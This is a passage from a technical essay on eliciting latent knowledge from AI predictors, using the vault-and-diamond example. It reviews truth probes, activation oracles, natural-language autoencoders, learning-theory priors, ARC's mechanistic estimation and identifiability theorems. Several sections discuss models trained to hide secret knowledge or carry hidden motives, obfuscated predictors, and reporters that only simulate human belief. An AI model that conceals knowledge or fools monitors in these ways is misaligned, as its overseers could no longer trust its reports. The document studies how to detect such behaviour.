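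Even a probe that transfers well may not be reliable enough for a vault. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted one truth direction on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and applied it unchanged to 15 fine-tuned versions. The median AUROC on new statements was 0.96. But at a threshold where the probe classified 1% of false statements as true, it classified only half of the true statements as true. If it did equally well in the vault, an owner who accepted a false "safe" for 1% of missing diamonds would get a "safe" for only half of the diamonds that were there.

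### Training a model to explain activations

A probe answers only one question, but a reporter should be able to answer any question. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to do this. An activation oracle receives another model's activations and a question in English, such as "Is this statement true?" They trained it on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about the other model's instructions, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and some required the oracle to predict the words before or after the activations.

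This is ARC's basic strategy of training a reporter on easy cases. Training took only about 90 hours of processor time for a model with 70 billion parameters. The weakness, as ARC would expect, is that an oracle could reconstruct the text the other model was reading and answer as any reader of that text would. Researchers call this text inversion, and it is a version of the human simulator.

To detect text inversion, the tests use questions whose answers aren't in the text. Some come from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), where models were trained to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One kind of model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. In another test, models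 had learned facts about invented people, and the text contained only a name. The oracles got about 14% of the facts right for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. These results show that oracles do more than invert text, but the oracles are far from reliable and gave wrong answers without any sign of doubt.

Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways of measuring an oracle's confidence, using four oracles and the secret-word test. Listing the possible answers beforehand and having the oracle score each one worked best. This method suits the question of whether the diamond is on its pedestal, but it doesn't suit identifying an attack nobody has thought of, because that attack can't be listed beforehand. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, improved the training in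 four ways but found only marginal gains in ability. They also say that text inversion still makes oracles hard to evaluate.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method for explaining activations without known answers about what they mean. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction. On three Claude models, the rebuilt activations accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

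This training doesn't reward agreement with people, which removes one advantage of the human simulator, but it also doesn't require the words to mean what people take them to mean. For that, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on first training the describing model on ordinary summaries of text. The descriptions still contain false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. The descriptions are more reliable about themes than details. For example, a description of a text on Korean history might name a source that the text never mentions.

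*how robust are natural language autoencoders* tested how much the plausibility of descriptions depends on where training starts. The paper counts a description as implausible if, for instance, it says a baking recipe is about dogs. When training began with implausible descriptions, the plausible share rose only from 0.08% to 0.7%. When it began with plausible ones, their share fell from 21% to 7.6%. If the same happens at larger scale, accurate reconstruction does little to keep descriptions truthful.

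The descriptions have nevertheless been useful for investigating models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an AI auditor a model with a hidden motive, and the auditor could use these descriptions to find the motive without seeing the model's training data. An investigator can check a suggestion in other ways before relying on it, but the owner of the vault needs a reporter whose answer of "safe" is reliable without further checks.

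Two explainers can also disagree. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the same activations to an oracle and an autoencoder and found that their answers shared only a minority of concepts, and that explanations drew partly on the explainer's own processing. A fluent account of a robbery may therefore come from the explainer's knowledge of robberies rather than from the predictor.

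### From sampled models to the class

The samples behind these results are narrower than the number of models suggests:

| Experiment | Models sampled |
|---|---|
| Mallen and colleagues | 96 fine-tuned versions of eight open models, 0.4 to 12 billion parameters |
| Roger and colleagues | Language models fine-tuned to predict measurements in four datasets |
| Johnston and colleagues | Fine-tuned versions of two open models, 7 and 8 billion parameters |
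| Ying and colleagues | Five open chat models and their base versions, 3 to 70 billion parameters |
| *Social Priors* | 15 fine-tuned versions of one open model, 32 billion parameters |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Three open models and Claude Haiku 3.5, with fine-tuned versions |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Three Claude models |

Even if a probe had worked perfectly on all 96 quirky models, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence), as in the earlier example of a hundred training runs. That figure assumes the models are independent draws from the class. Fine-tuning changes a model only slightly, so it may be fairer to count eight draws, in which case the failure rate could be as high as 31%. By the same reasoning, 15 versions of a single model count as only one draw.

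The models studied also aren't a random sample. Researchers mostly use the open models they can get, while the guarantee has to cover the models developers will train next, on other data and at a larger scale. The Llama and Mistral results show how much can change between two models of nearly the same size. A worst-case guarantee also requires that the class contain no bad predictor, which no sample can establish, however large.

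In these tests, unlike in real use, the researchers could score every method because they had planted the errors or secrets, or had correct answers from elsewhere. Planted behavior may also be unusually easy to find. Karvonen and colleagues point out that their fine-tuned models differ from the originals in only a few respects, while realistic post-training causes richer changes.

### Who can check that a model belongs

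Suppose someone proved a guarantee for networks with a standard architecture and random starting weights, trained by gradient descent on human text. To rely on it, the vault's owner would have to know that the predictor was such a network. Anyone with the weights can check the architecture. The developer also has the starting weights and the training data, but someone who downloads the finished model usually doesn't.

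A developer could give an outside evaluator the random seed, the data and regular snapshots of the weights. The evaluator could then repeat some stretches of training and compare the results, allowing for small differences between machines. If the developer had falsified 1% of the stretches, repeating 300 chosen at random would expose this with a probability of about 95%. Checking the first snapshot too would reveal starting weights like those in Abbe and Sandon's proof. But the developer may not know how much of the text people wrote, because web text now includes the output of other models.

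Such a check establishes how a network was trained, but the guarantee would still need a proof that every network trained this way is readable, and nobody has one. One could instead define the class by a property the method needs, such as the predictor containing a direction that tracks whether the diamond is there. A guarantee for that class would be easier to prove, but membership would be harder to check, because people could test the direction only in scenes they can label, where the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers.

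Christiano points out in *Returning to ARC* that because nobody understands why a network works, nobody knows which changes in its inputs would make it stop working. For example, a model might answer truthfully only when its inputs look like training. It would then pass every membership test that resembled training and leave the class as soon as its owner began to rely on it.

Developers and evaluators can partly check their method by copying the new model, planting a secret in the copy, and testing whether the method recovers it. This requires the weights but no training history, so people who download a model can do it too. If the method fails, there is good reason not to trust it on that model. Even if it recovers the secret, it may still miss what the model learned by itself, which may be harder to find.

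## Weighting models by a prior from learning theory

No sample of trained models, however large, can show that a class contains no unreadable ones. An average-case guarantee is weaker, but it requires a probability distribution over models and a justification for it. A similar choice arises in learning theory, the mathematical study of when data are enough for reliable prediction. The designer of a learner has to restrict or weight the possible answers before seeing the data.

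### Why a learner can't treat all rules alike

Suppose a learner sees 20 scenes labeled "yes" or "no" and considers every possible rule for labeling scenes equally likely. For any new scene, exactly half of the rules that fit the 20 labels give "yes", so the learner can't use those labels to predict the new one. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, call a restriction on the rules a learner considers an inductive bias. In their example, a learner predicts from color and softness whether a papaya is tasty, and it considers only rules under which the tasty papayas fall inside a rectangle on a plot of color against softness. The designer chooses this restriction before seeing any data, so it should be based on prior knowledge about papayas.

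The simplest restriction is a finite class H. Suppose that some rule in H labels every scene correctly, that the m training scenes are independent draws from one distribution D, and that the learner returns any rule in H that fits all of them. If

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the rule errs on no more than a fraction ε of new scenes from D. Schapire and Mittal (2013), in *COS 511*, a set of lecture notes, give a short proof:

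1. Call a rule bad if it errs on more than a fraction ε of scenes. A bad rule fits one random scene with probability at most 1 − ε, and all m scenes with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm).
2. H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits every scene is at most |H|e^(−εm).
3. The condition on m makes this number at most δ.

With ε and δ both at 0.01, the bound gives these figures:

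| Class of rules | Labeled scenes needed |
|---|---|
| 2¹⁰⁰ rules | about 7,400 |
| 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rules | about 69,800 |
| All programs of up to a billion bits | about 69 billion |

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use the last class to show that requiring a class to be finite can be a mild restriction. The number of scenes needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so squaring the number of rules less than doubles the number of scenes. But the bound doesn't cover computation, and finding a billion-bit program that fits the data could take impractically long.

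A prior can replace the hard limit. Each rule h gets a weight p(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and a share p(h)δ of the total chance of failure δ. The same proof then works with ln(1/p(h)) in place of ln|H|. If each extra bit halves the weight, a 100-bit rule needs about 7,400 scenes and a 1,000-bit rule about 69,800, even though the class is now infinite. A learner with no preference among rules gets no such bound. Schapire and Mittal point out that if the class can produce every pattern of labels, the number of scenes needed always exceeds the number available.

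### Where the bound stops

A developer could apply this theorem to reporters. Let H contain every reporter of up to 100 bits (a toy limit), including a direct translator and a human simulator, and let D be the distribution of scenes that people can label. After 7,400 scenes, the learner very probably has a reporter that is right on 99% of such scenes. The translator and the simulator agree on these scenes and both meet that standard, so the learner could return the simulator and still satisfy the theorem.

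If one scene in 200 contained a hidden theft and the labels were correct, 7,400 scenes would almost certainly be enough data to expose the simulator. But people can't label thefts they can't detect. And if only one scene in a million contains a hidden theft, the chance that 7,400 scenes include even one is about 0.7%. A planner searching for good-looking footage may nevertheless select such scenes.

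The theorem also can't be used to choose among M₁, M₂ and M₃, because they make the same forecasts. A prior can help with ontology identification only if it is over what happens inside models and someone shows that it resembles what training produces.

### How a guarantee transfers from one distribution to another

Suppose somebody proves that method A rarely fails on models drawn from a prior P. Developers don't draw models from P, though. They train them, which produces models according to some other distribution Q. A simple condition connects the two. If training never makes any set of models more than c times as likely as the prior does, and F is the set of models on which A fails, then

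Q(F) ≤ c · P(F).

A's failure probability on trained models is at most c times its failure probability under the prior. If A fails on one model in a million under the prior and c is 1,000, it fails on at most one trained model in a thousand. If c is a million, the bound is 1, so A could fail on every trained model.

Complexity theorists apply the same reasoning to running time. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) restates the result that if one distribution dominates another in this way, any algorithm that is fast on average under the first is also fast on average under the second.

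Selection makes c large. In the earlier example, a predictor starts with odds of one in a million, and its odds double every round, so after 20 rounds it is about 500,000 times as likely. Learning is also a kind of selection. Suppose training amounted to drawing random networks until one forecast the footage well. If a fraction p of the prior's weight is on networks that forecast well, training makes them 1/p times as likely, so c = 1/p. With p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, c is about 10³⁰, and A would need a failure probability below about 10⁻³² under the prior for developers to be 99% sure of success.

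They could instead restrict the prior to random networks that forecast well, which lowers c to 1 in this example. But they would then have to prove that A works on most good predictors, which nobody can do yet. So the transfer bound doesn't remove the need to understand trained networks. It does show how far a theorem about random networks carries over to trained ones, and its condition is weaker than it looks, because c only has to be small for the set F. Training may favor many kinds of unusual models as long as it doesn't much favor the ones that A misreads.

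Developers need an argument about training to estimate c. They can't measure it by counting failures, for the same reason that a hundred training runs reveal little about one-in-a-million predictors. No useful c exists if someone might plant an obfuscated predictor.

### A prior that covers every training process

The universal prior, which halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its shortest description, seems to avoid this problem. It dominates every computable distribution, which means that each such distribution gives any model at most c times its weight under the prior, for some finite c. Training is a computable process, so a finite c exists for any architecture and data. An average-case guarantee under the universal prior would then cover every way of training a model.

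The drawback is the size of c, which is roughly 2 to the power of the number of bits needed to describe the training process. A process that takes only 1,000 bits to describe can have a c of about 10³⁰¹, and real training data take up far more than 1,000 bits.

Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved a further obstacle. Take any algorithm that always finishes. Under the universal prior, its average running time on inputs of length n equals its worst running time on such inputs, up to a constant factor. The proof relies on the worst input being easy to describe:

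1. For each length n, a program can run the algorithm on every input of that length and pick the first one that takes longest.
2. That input therefore has a short description, namely the program and the number n.
3. So the universal prior gives it at least a fixed share, 1/c, of all its weight on inputs of length n.
4. That single input raises the average to at least 1/c of the worst case.

Their example is Quicksort, a common sorting method. On randomly ordered lists of n items it takes about n log n steps, but some versions take about n² steps on lists already in order. For 1,000 items, that is roughly 10,000 steps versus a million, ignoring constant factors. Sorted lists are a tiny fraction of all lists, but they are simple, so the universal prior gives them a lot of weight, and the average number of steps under that prior becomes proportional to n².

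*Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2006) gives a version for algorithms that make errors. For a suitable distribution of this kind, if a fast algorithm answers a computable yes-or-no question wrongly on at most 1/n³ of the inputs of size n, then some fast algorithm answers it correctly on every input.

The same reasoning applies to method A if a program can recognize its failures. "The first n-bit predictor on which A fails" is then a short description, and the universal prior gives that predictor a fixed share of its weight, so for large enough n, averaging over the prior doesn't make the problem easier. But the share could be as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, in which case requiring a failure rate of at most 1/n³ rules out failing on this predictor only once n exceeds about 2³³³ bits. The theorem therefore still allows a method that fails on 1% of the universal prior at every size anyone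 could build, though it rules out hard cases becoming negligible as models grow. The theorem also requires an exact test for whether A has failed, which ARC doesn't have.

Because of such results, Bogdanov and Trevisan study only distributions that an efficient program can compute or sample from. This suits ontology identification, since training is a sampler with limited running time. Some priors with a suitable time limit again dominate every distribution that an efficient program can sample from.

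Under these priors, the hard cases are inputs with a large computational depth. An input's depth is the difference in length between its shortest description and its shortest description that is quick to unpack. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* describes a result by Antunes and Fortnow that connects depth to worst-case running time. Under a strong assumption about removing randomness from algorithms, a problem is easy on average for every efficiently sampled distribution exactly when some algorithm solves it on each input in time at most exponential in the input's depth (plus a term for the input's length). A later version of the result uses a probabilistic notion of depth and doesn't need the assumption.

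A random string has almost no depth, because it has no short description. A string of zeros also has almost none, because its short description is quick to unpack. AlphaZero's weights may be deep, because their short description is very slow to unpack. If trained networks are generally deep, a method could do well on average and still be slow on the models developers care about.

### Kosoy's demands on a prior

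The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has built a research programme around finding a better prior. In *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda* (2018), she set out to define aligned agents mathematically and to prove bounds on their regret, which is the gap between what an agent achieves and what it would have achieved if it had known its environment from the start.

The prior has to be rich enough to describe the real world, an agent using it has to be able to learn, and the calculations have to be feasible. AIXI's prior meets only the first requirement. Its calculations are impossible, and it includes worlds with traps, which are mistakes that an agent can never undo. For example, two vaults may look the same, but pressing a red button destroys the diamond in one, and *not* pressing it on the first day destroys the diamond in the other. No agent can do well in both, because it has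 to choose before it has any evidence. For a class of models to be learnable, it must leave out such pairs, or the agent must have some help. In Kosoy's work on delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand decisions to an advisor who knows how to avoid the traps.

The finite-class theorem assumes that H contains a correct rule. An agent in the real world can't rely on this, because the world is bigger than the agent and contains it. With Alexander Appel, Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis is a *set* of probability distributions. One hypothesis might state that the vault's door stays shut at night and leave everything else open. The agent values a policy π under a hypothesis H by its worst case,

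min over μ in H of E_μ[utility of π],

and averages these values over its prior on hypotheses. It gets a useful guarantee if some hypothesis correctly describes part of the world, even if none describes all of it. This mixes the two kinds of guarantee, with an average over hypotheses and a worst case inside each one.

### Values about which computations are running

Kosoy's most direct contribution to ontology identification is *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021). A physicalist agent has hypotheses about the state of the physical world together with the outputs of all programs, including the agent's own. It is uncertain about the outputs as well as the physical state, because it can't run every program. AIXI's hypotheses, by contrast, are about its own inputs, and AIXI-atomic's are about atoms.

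A construction called the bridge transform then determines which programs the physical world is running. Roughly, a program counts as running if the physical state depends on its output. For example, a calculator shows 56 after someone enters 7 × 8. If the multiplication program had a different output, the display would be different too, so the calculator is running that program. A stone next to the calculator isn't running it, because the stone would be the same whatever the program's output.

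The agent's utility depends on which programs are running and on what they output. It can value a world in which a certain mind exists and is happy, treating the mind as a program. This avoids AIXI-atomic's trouble with new physics, because the program is the same mathematical object whether the world consists of classical atoms or quantum fields, and the value doesn't need rebinding. The storage format shouldn't matter either, so M₁ and M₃ could both count as running the same simulation of the room. But the definition isn't an efficient test, so a method would still have to work out which programs a given network runs.

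It also suits some values better than others. A diamond, for example, isn't obviously a program. The vault's owner could ask for a world in which their mind concludes that the diamond is safe, but a perfect fake would satisfy that request, just as it satisfies the human simulator. To do better, the owner would have to describe the diamond itself in terms of computations, which is close to the original problem.

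The best-known objection concerns what Kosoy calls the monotonicity principle, under which the agent can't, in effect, treat an extra running program as making the world worse. The bridge transform can establish that a program is running but not that it isn't, and the agent assumes the worst within each hypothesis. An agent that disliked some program would therefore assume the program was running no matter what the agent did, so the dislike would never affect its choices. The agent can prefer a happy life to a miserable one, but it can't prefer that a miserable life never happen. Many people think some lives are worse than no life, so this is a serious restriction on a theory of human values.

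One reply is to accept the restriction and give the worst possible life the same value as no life. The agent would still improve lives wherever it could, but it would have no reason to prevent the worst ones from starting. It seems to me that this changes the values to save the formalism. The other reply is to change the mathematics, as Marcus Ogren attempted in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025).

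Kosoy's 2022 proposal, PreDCA, builds on physicalism. The AI looks for running programs that pursue goals effectively, identifies its user among those that existed before it did, infers the user's utility function, and acts on it. Programmers don't have to write down the user's values, but the AI has to infer them correctly from the user's program.

Her later papers mostly develop the learning theory. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves regret bounds for an agent that repeatedly chooses among options, knowing only a set of possible distributions for each option's outcomes. She and Appel extended such bounds to a much wider range of decisions in 2025. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025) lets a learner give several answers, and counts them as correct if one is right and the true hypothesis permits all of them. The best possible number of mistakes over N rounds is then roughly constant,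 proportional to √N, or proportional to N, depending on the class of hypotheses.

None of this yet supplies a prior that is at once rich, learnable and feasible. If Kosoy finds one, developers would build an agent that uses it, so they wouldn't need to estimate c for ordinary training. As with a language fixed in advance, the guarantee would protect only the people who adopt the prior.

### ARC's matching sampling principle

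ARC starts from ordinary networks instead. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) concerns the estimator that ARC hopes to use to calculate how often a model will cause a catastrophe. The obvious method, running the model on random inputs and counting the catastrophes, takes far too long when they are rare. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, it would take about 10¹⁸ random runs to see one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately with a million runs and multiply the results.

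Few networks have such a simple structure, so ARC wants an estimator that works from a fuller explanation of the network. The estimator must be "mechanistic". ARC hasn't defined this word exactly, but the main requirement is that the estimator never assume that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. Suppose a network answers 1 on each of the hundred inputs checked, and the explanation gives no reason to expect an average other than 0. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, while a mechanistic estimator would count only the hundred checked answers and return 100 divided by the number of possible inputs.

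The matching sampling principle is the conjecture that such an estimator can always do at least as well as sampling. For every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights θ there is an explanation π of about the same length or shorter, such that G takes no longer than 1/ε² runs of the network (up to a constant factor) and

E_u[(G(θ, π, u, ε) − E_x[M_θ(u, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_u[Var_x M_θ(u, x)].

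The right-hand side is the error of sampling with 1/ε² runs. The network's input has two parts, a context u and the rest, x. ARC added the context after noticing that an explanation could otherwise just contain the answer. Since π can't list the answers for every context, it has to contain something more general. The estimator needs to be accurate only on average over random contexts, because a context could itself be the code of a difficult program that π contains nothing about.

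This conjecture resembles the weak claim about translators, because each network has a good explanation but perhaps nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version, "train and explain", which is closer to the strong claim. In this version, every training algorithm must have a matching explaining algorithm that takes about as long, receives the same random seed, and produces the explanation. Accuracy is then also averaged over seeds. If explaining takes as long as training, doing both takes twice as long as training alone. ARC considers this a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe, though it is well above the small overhead that ARC asked for in its 2021 report.

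### What ARC has proved for random networks

ARC gets a claim about random networks by treating all the weights as the context, which leaves nothing for π to explain. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) proved such a claim for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that alternate between weighted sums and a fixed nonlinear function. Their algorithm takes the weights of one network and estimates its average output over random inputs without running the network.

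The algorithm starts from the known distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution at each layer in turn. It describes each distribution by its cumulants: the first are the averages, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. For wide networks, each further order of cumulant the algorithm tracks divides the squared error by roughly the width n.

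For a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², while sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but most of the experiments used ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

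The advantage was larger for rare events. The algorithm estimated probabilities of around two in a million to within 30%, using as much computation as 5,695 sampling runs. That many runs would usually produce no event that rare.

These results bound the squared error averaged over random weights, so the error may be enormous for some unusual network. By contrast, sampling N random inputs gives an expected squared error of 1/N of the output's variance for *every* network. Suppose the algorithm's average error on random networks matches that of a million samples. If c is 100, the transfer bound guarantees that its average error on trained networks is no worse than that of 10,000 samples, assuming outputs of similar variance. If c is a million, the bound guarantees only the accuracy of a single sample.

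One experiment suggests that training matters in practice. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent, perhaps because the guarantees apply only to random networks and the small network was no longer random.

### Treating a trained network as typical of something else

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the whole project to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would update the explanation after each step of training. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the explanation would have to specify which ones.

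ARC hopes to do this by changing the distribution. A trained network is very unusual among random ones, but it might be typical of a more structured distribution. Suppose training produces a version of M₃ in which the first layer computes waves and the remaining weights have no pattern. The explanation would describe the wave transform and treat the rest as random. In the transfer bound, this replaces a prior under which c is huge with one under which c is close to 1.

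This idea comes from *sophistication*, a measure of how much structure a string has. A random string has no short description, but "it's random" covers everything important about it. Its sophistication is low because a short program can specify a large set of strings of which it is a typical member. The Alignment Research Center describes this approach as an attempt to turn worst-case problems into average-case ones.

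The new distribution can't be too specific. A distribution that gives all its weight to a single network makes that network perfectly typical, but then a claim about the distribution's average is just a claim about that network, and somebody still has to prove it. The plan needs a family of distributions with short descriptions and one estimator that works for all of them.

*Competing with sampling* outlines a way to get there. The first step is to find an estimator that works for every network that has no shorter description that is quick to unpack. For any other network, the shortest such description serves as the explanation, and the estimator is applied to that. The hope is that any structure that could mislead the estimator would also allow a shorter description. ARC has since said that this probably doesn't work quite as stated. For example, a network might begin by running its own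 weights through a function that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The useful structure could then be in the function's output, and compressing the weights wouldn't reveal it.

In a version of the principle for random programs, an estimator given no explanation would have to predict the average output of a random program stopped after a million steps. Every program has some fixed probability, so even though the requirement concerns an average, the estimator has to become accurate on each program, however strange, as the permitted error ε shrinks. This resembles Li and Vitányi's theorem and has the same practical caveat. A particular 300-bit program has a probability of about 2⁻³⁰⁰, so the estimator can be wrong about it until ε is extremely small.

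Progress on trained networks is limited so far. In 2025, ARC reported a partial solution for networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the last layer's weights. The estimator has to work for any setting of those weights, on average over the random first layer. ARC believed an explaining algorithm could collect the information it needs during training, but had not yet found an efficient way to do the final calculation in general.

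Even a complete solution would produce numbers, such as the probability that a detector reports a catastrophe, and the detector might be fooled just as the vault's camera is. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore proposes using the explanation a second time. Once the cameras are robust against accidental tampering, developers would explain why the detector normally reports no catastrophe and flag any input on which it does so for an unusual reason. They would then train the model to avoid both catastrophes and flags. This second use is the part that bears on whether the diamond is really there, and it is the least developed. According to ARC's 2026 account, nobody has turned it into a precise conjecture, and it is mostly on hold while ARC works on the estimators.

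## Assumptions that make the translation unique

Researchers can define a class of world models by how their hidden variables relate to the observations, rather than by how training produced them. If the definition is strict enough, any two models in the class that make the same forecasts must have the same hidden variables, up to harmless relabelling. Statisticians then call those variables identifiable. If a person's world model and an AI's both belong to such a class and make the same forecasts, a proof of identifiability also proves that one translates into the other.

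### Two causes that nobody can tell apart

Suppose two hidden quantities affect the vault's sensors: z₁, the diamond's distance to the left or right of its usual place, and z₂, the brightness of a lamp. Both follow the standard Gaussian distribution (the bell curve) and vary independently, and every sensor reports some weighted sum of the two. An AI could forecast the sensors equally well with a different pair:

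u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These are also independent standard Gaussians, and every sensor reading is a weighted sum of them too. They are the old axes turned by 45°, apart from a sign. Any other angle would work as well, because the probability density of a pair (z₁, z₂) depends only on z₁² + z₂². Both models assign the same probability to every possible set of readings, so no amount of data can determine which axis is the diamond's position. If the diamond hasn't moved but the lamp is unusually bright (z₂ = 3), a reporter that takes u₁ for the diamond's position wrongly reports a shift of 2.1.

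Independent component analysis (ICA) is the study of when independent causes can be recovered from mixtures of them. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) explains that the trouble with rotation comes from the Gaussian distribution, not from a weakness in the proofs. If z₁ and z₂ were instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the points (z₁, z₂) would fill a square. Turning the axes by 45° would stand the square on one corner, so a large u₁ would force u₂ to be near zero. The new pair would no longer be independent, so one could recover the original axes from the data.

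Forré proves a strong version of this for weighted sums:

Let X = AZ + μ + E, where Z₁, …, Zₖ are independent causes, A is a fixed matrix of weights, μ is a constant, and E is Gaussian noise independent of Z. Suppose that the columns of A are linearly independent, and that no cause is constant or the sum of some variable and independent Gaussian noise. Then any other description of X that meets the same conditions has the same causes, up to order, scale and an added constant.

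The theorem identifies the axes, but not which of the k causes is the diamond. A few labels or a known causal order may be enough to determine that. Forré also points out that knowing A doesn't always reveal the causes in a particular case, because noise hides part of each value. The owner might know exactly how the diamond's position affects the sensors without knowing where the diamond was on the night of the robbery.

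### Nonlinear mixing

Footage isn't a weighted sum of the things in a room. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that if the sensors may depend on the causes in any smooth way, independence no longer determines the causes, whatever their distributions. For two sensors with continuous readings x₁ and x₂, anyone can construct a false pair of causes:

1. Replace x₁ with its percentile v₁ among all scenes. This number is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
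2. Replace x₂ with its percentile v₂ among the scenes that have the same x₁.
3. Since v₂ is spread evenly whatever v₁ is, the two are independent, and together they determine both readings.

So v₁ and v₂ qualify as independent causes and explain the data perfectly, even though v₁ is just a rescaled sensor reading. If x₁ is the brightness of the pedestal in the camera's picture, a model with v₁ as a "cause" represents how the pedestal looks rather than what is on it. A reporter that reads v₁ has the same fault as a human simulator, and independence alone doesn't exclude it.

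### Side information, interventions and sparsity

Side information can determine the axes even for Gaussian causes. Suppose the lamp's brightness varies twice as much at night, so its variance is 4, while the diamond's position varies as much as it does during the day. Then u₁ and u₂ are uncorrelated during the day but have a correlation of −0.6 at night, so a developer who knows the time of each recording can reject u₁ and u₂. If both quantities varied twice as much at night, the developer could not use the recordings to rule anything out.

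In 2020, Khemakhem and colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind, which *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) summarizes. The theorem requires that the causes be independent once the side information is fixed, and that their distributions belong to a sufficiently rich exponential family, a broad group that includes the Gaussians. Under these conditions, a model that fits the data recovers each cause separately, perhaps on a distorted scale. The 2026 paper uses modest side information, namely which recordings come from the same physical system.

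These theorems assume unlimited data. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026) notes that the original results gave no guidance on how many samples developers need. The theorems also assume that only the side information connects the causes, but a guard may move because the diamond has moved. *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows* (2025) gives every cause its own side information, which must predict that cause so well that the other causes and their side information add nothing to the prediction.

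Interventions provide stronger evidence. If someone bolts the diamond down while the lamp varies, z₁ stays constant, but u₁ and u₂ always change by opposite amounts. Kartik Ahuja, Sébastien Lachapelle and others have proved that such experiments identify the causes under suitable conditions. The vault's developers can experiment by moving a diamond or dimming a lamp, but they can't stage a kind of robbery that nobody has thought of.

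Under a sparsity assumption, each cause affects few sensors. Suppose the diamond affects sensors 1 and 2 and the lamp affects sensors 2 and 3, each with a weight of 1. The original axes give four nonzero weights, turning them by 45° gives five, and most other angles give six. The original axes are therefore the sparsest, apart from swapping them or changing their signs. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) cites proofs that sparsity can identify causes without side information, even if the causes aren't independent. Its own method uses the geometry of how differently the causes influence the sensors.

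*Kinks vs. Smoothness* (2026) considers very smooth mixing of causes whose distributions have a sharp peak, as the Laplace distribution does. The peak leaves a crease in the data that smooth mixing can bend but not remove.

According to *Complete or Sparse* (2026), many recent results are weaker and identify the causes only up to a linear transformation, so each variable in the model may be a mixture of several causes. By that standard M₁ and M₃ are equivalent, because a Fourier transform is linear. A linear probe with enough suitable labels could find the diamond in either, but method A, which looks for a few variables, would still fail on M₃. *Complete or Sparse* combines these results with the assumption that causes are sparse and never negative, which can make the answer unique.

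Every one of these assumptions has to hold for the person's model as well as the AI's:

| Assumption | The AI's model | The person's model | Can anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sums | Independent causes with no Gaussian part | The same | Developers can test the AI's variables if they can read them |
| Side information | Causes that are independent once it is fixed and that respond to it in different ways | The same, with the same side information | Partly, by comparing recordings made under different conditions |
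| Interventions | One variable responds when only the diamond changes | The person knows what changed and that nothing else did | Yes, for changes that people can stage |
| Sparsity | Each variable affects few sensors | Each concept does too | Developers can measure the AI's; for people it is mostly a guess |

The assumptions in the column about the person are the weakest. Nobody can list the variables in an owner's head, and there is little reason to think they are independent. For example, "diamond", "guard" and "safe" are certainly not independent of each other.

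### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a translation theorem that allows the two models to look very different inside. They call a model's hidden variable a latent. The theorem concerns two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as the pictures from two cameras, and has three conditions:

- **Agreement.** The person and the AI give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
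- **Mediation.** Once the AI's latent Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). The latent therefore explains everything that the observations have in common.
- **Redundancy.** Either observation alone determines the person's latent Λ′, so Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

If these hold, Λ determines Λ′, which means that the person's concept is a function of the AI's. When the conditions hold exactly, the proof is short:

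1. Fix the value of Λ. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are now independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too.
2. By redundancy, f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are always equal.
3. A variable that is independent of itself can't vary. So for each value of Λ, there is only one possible value of Λ′.

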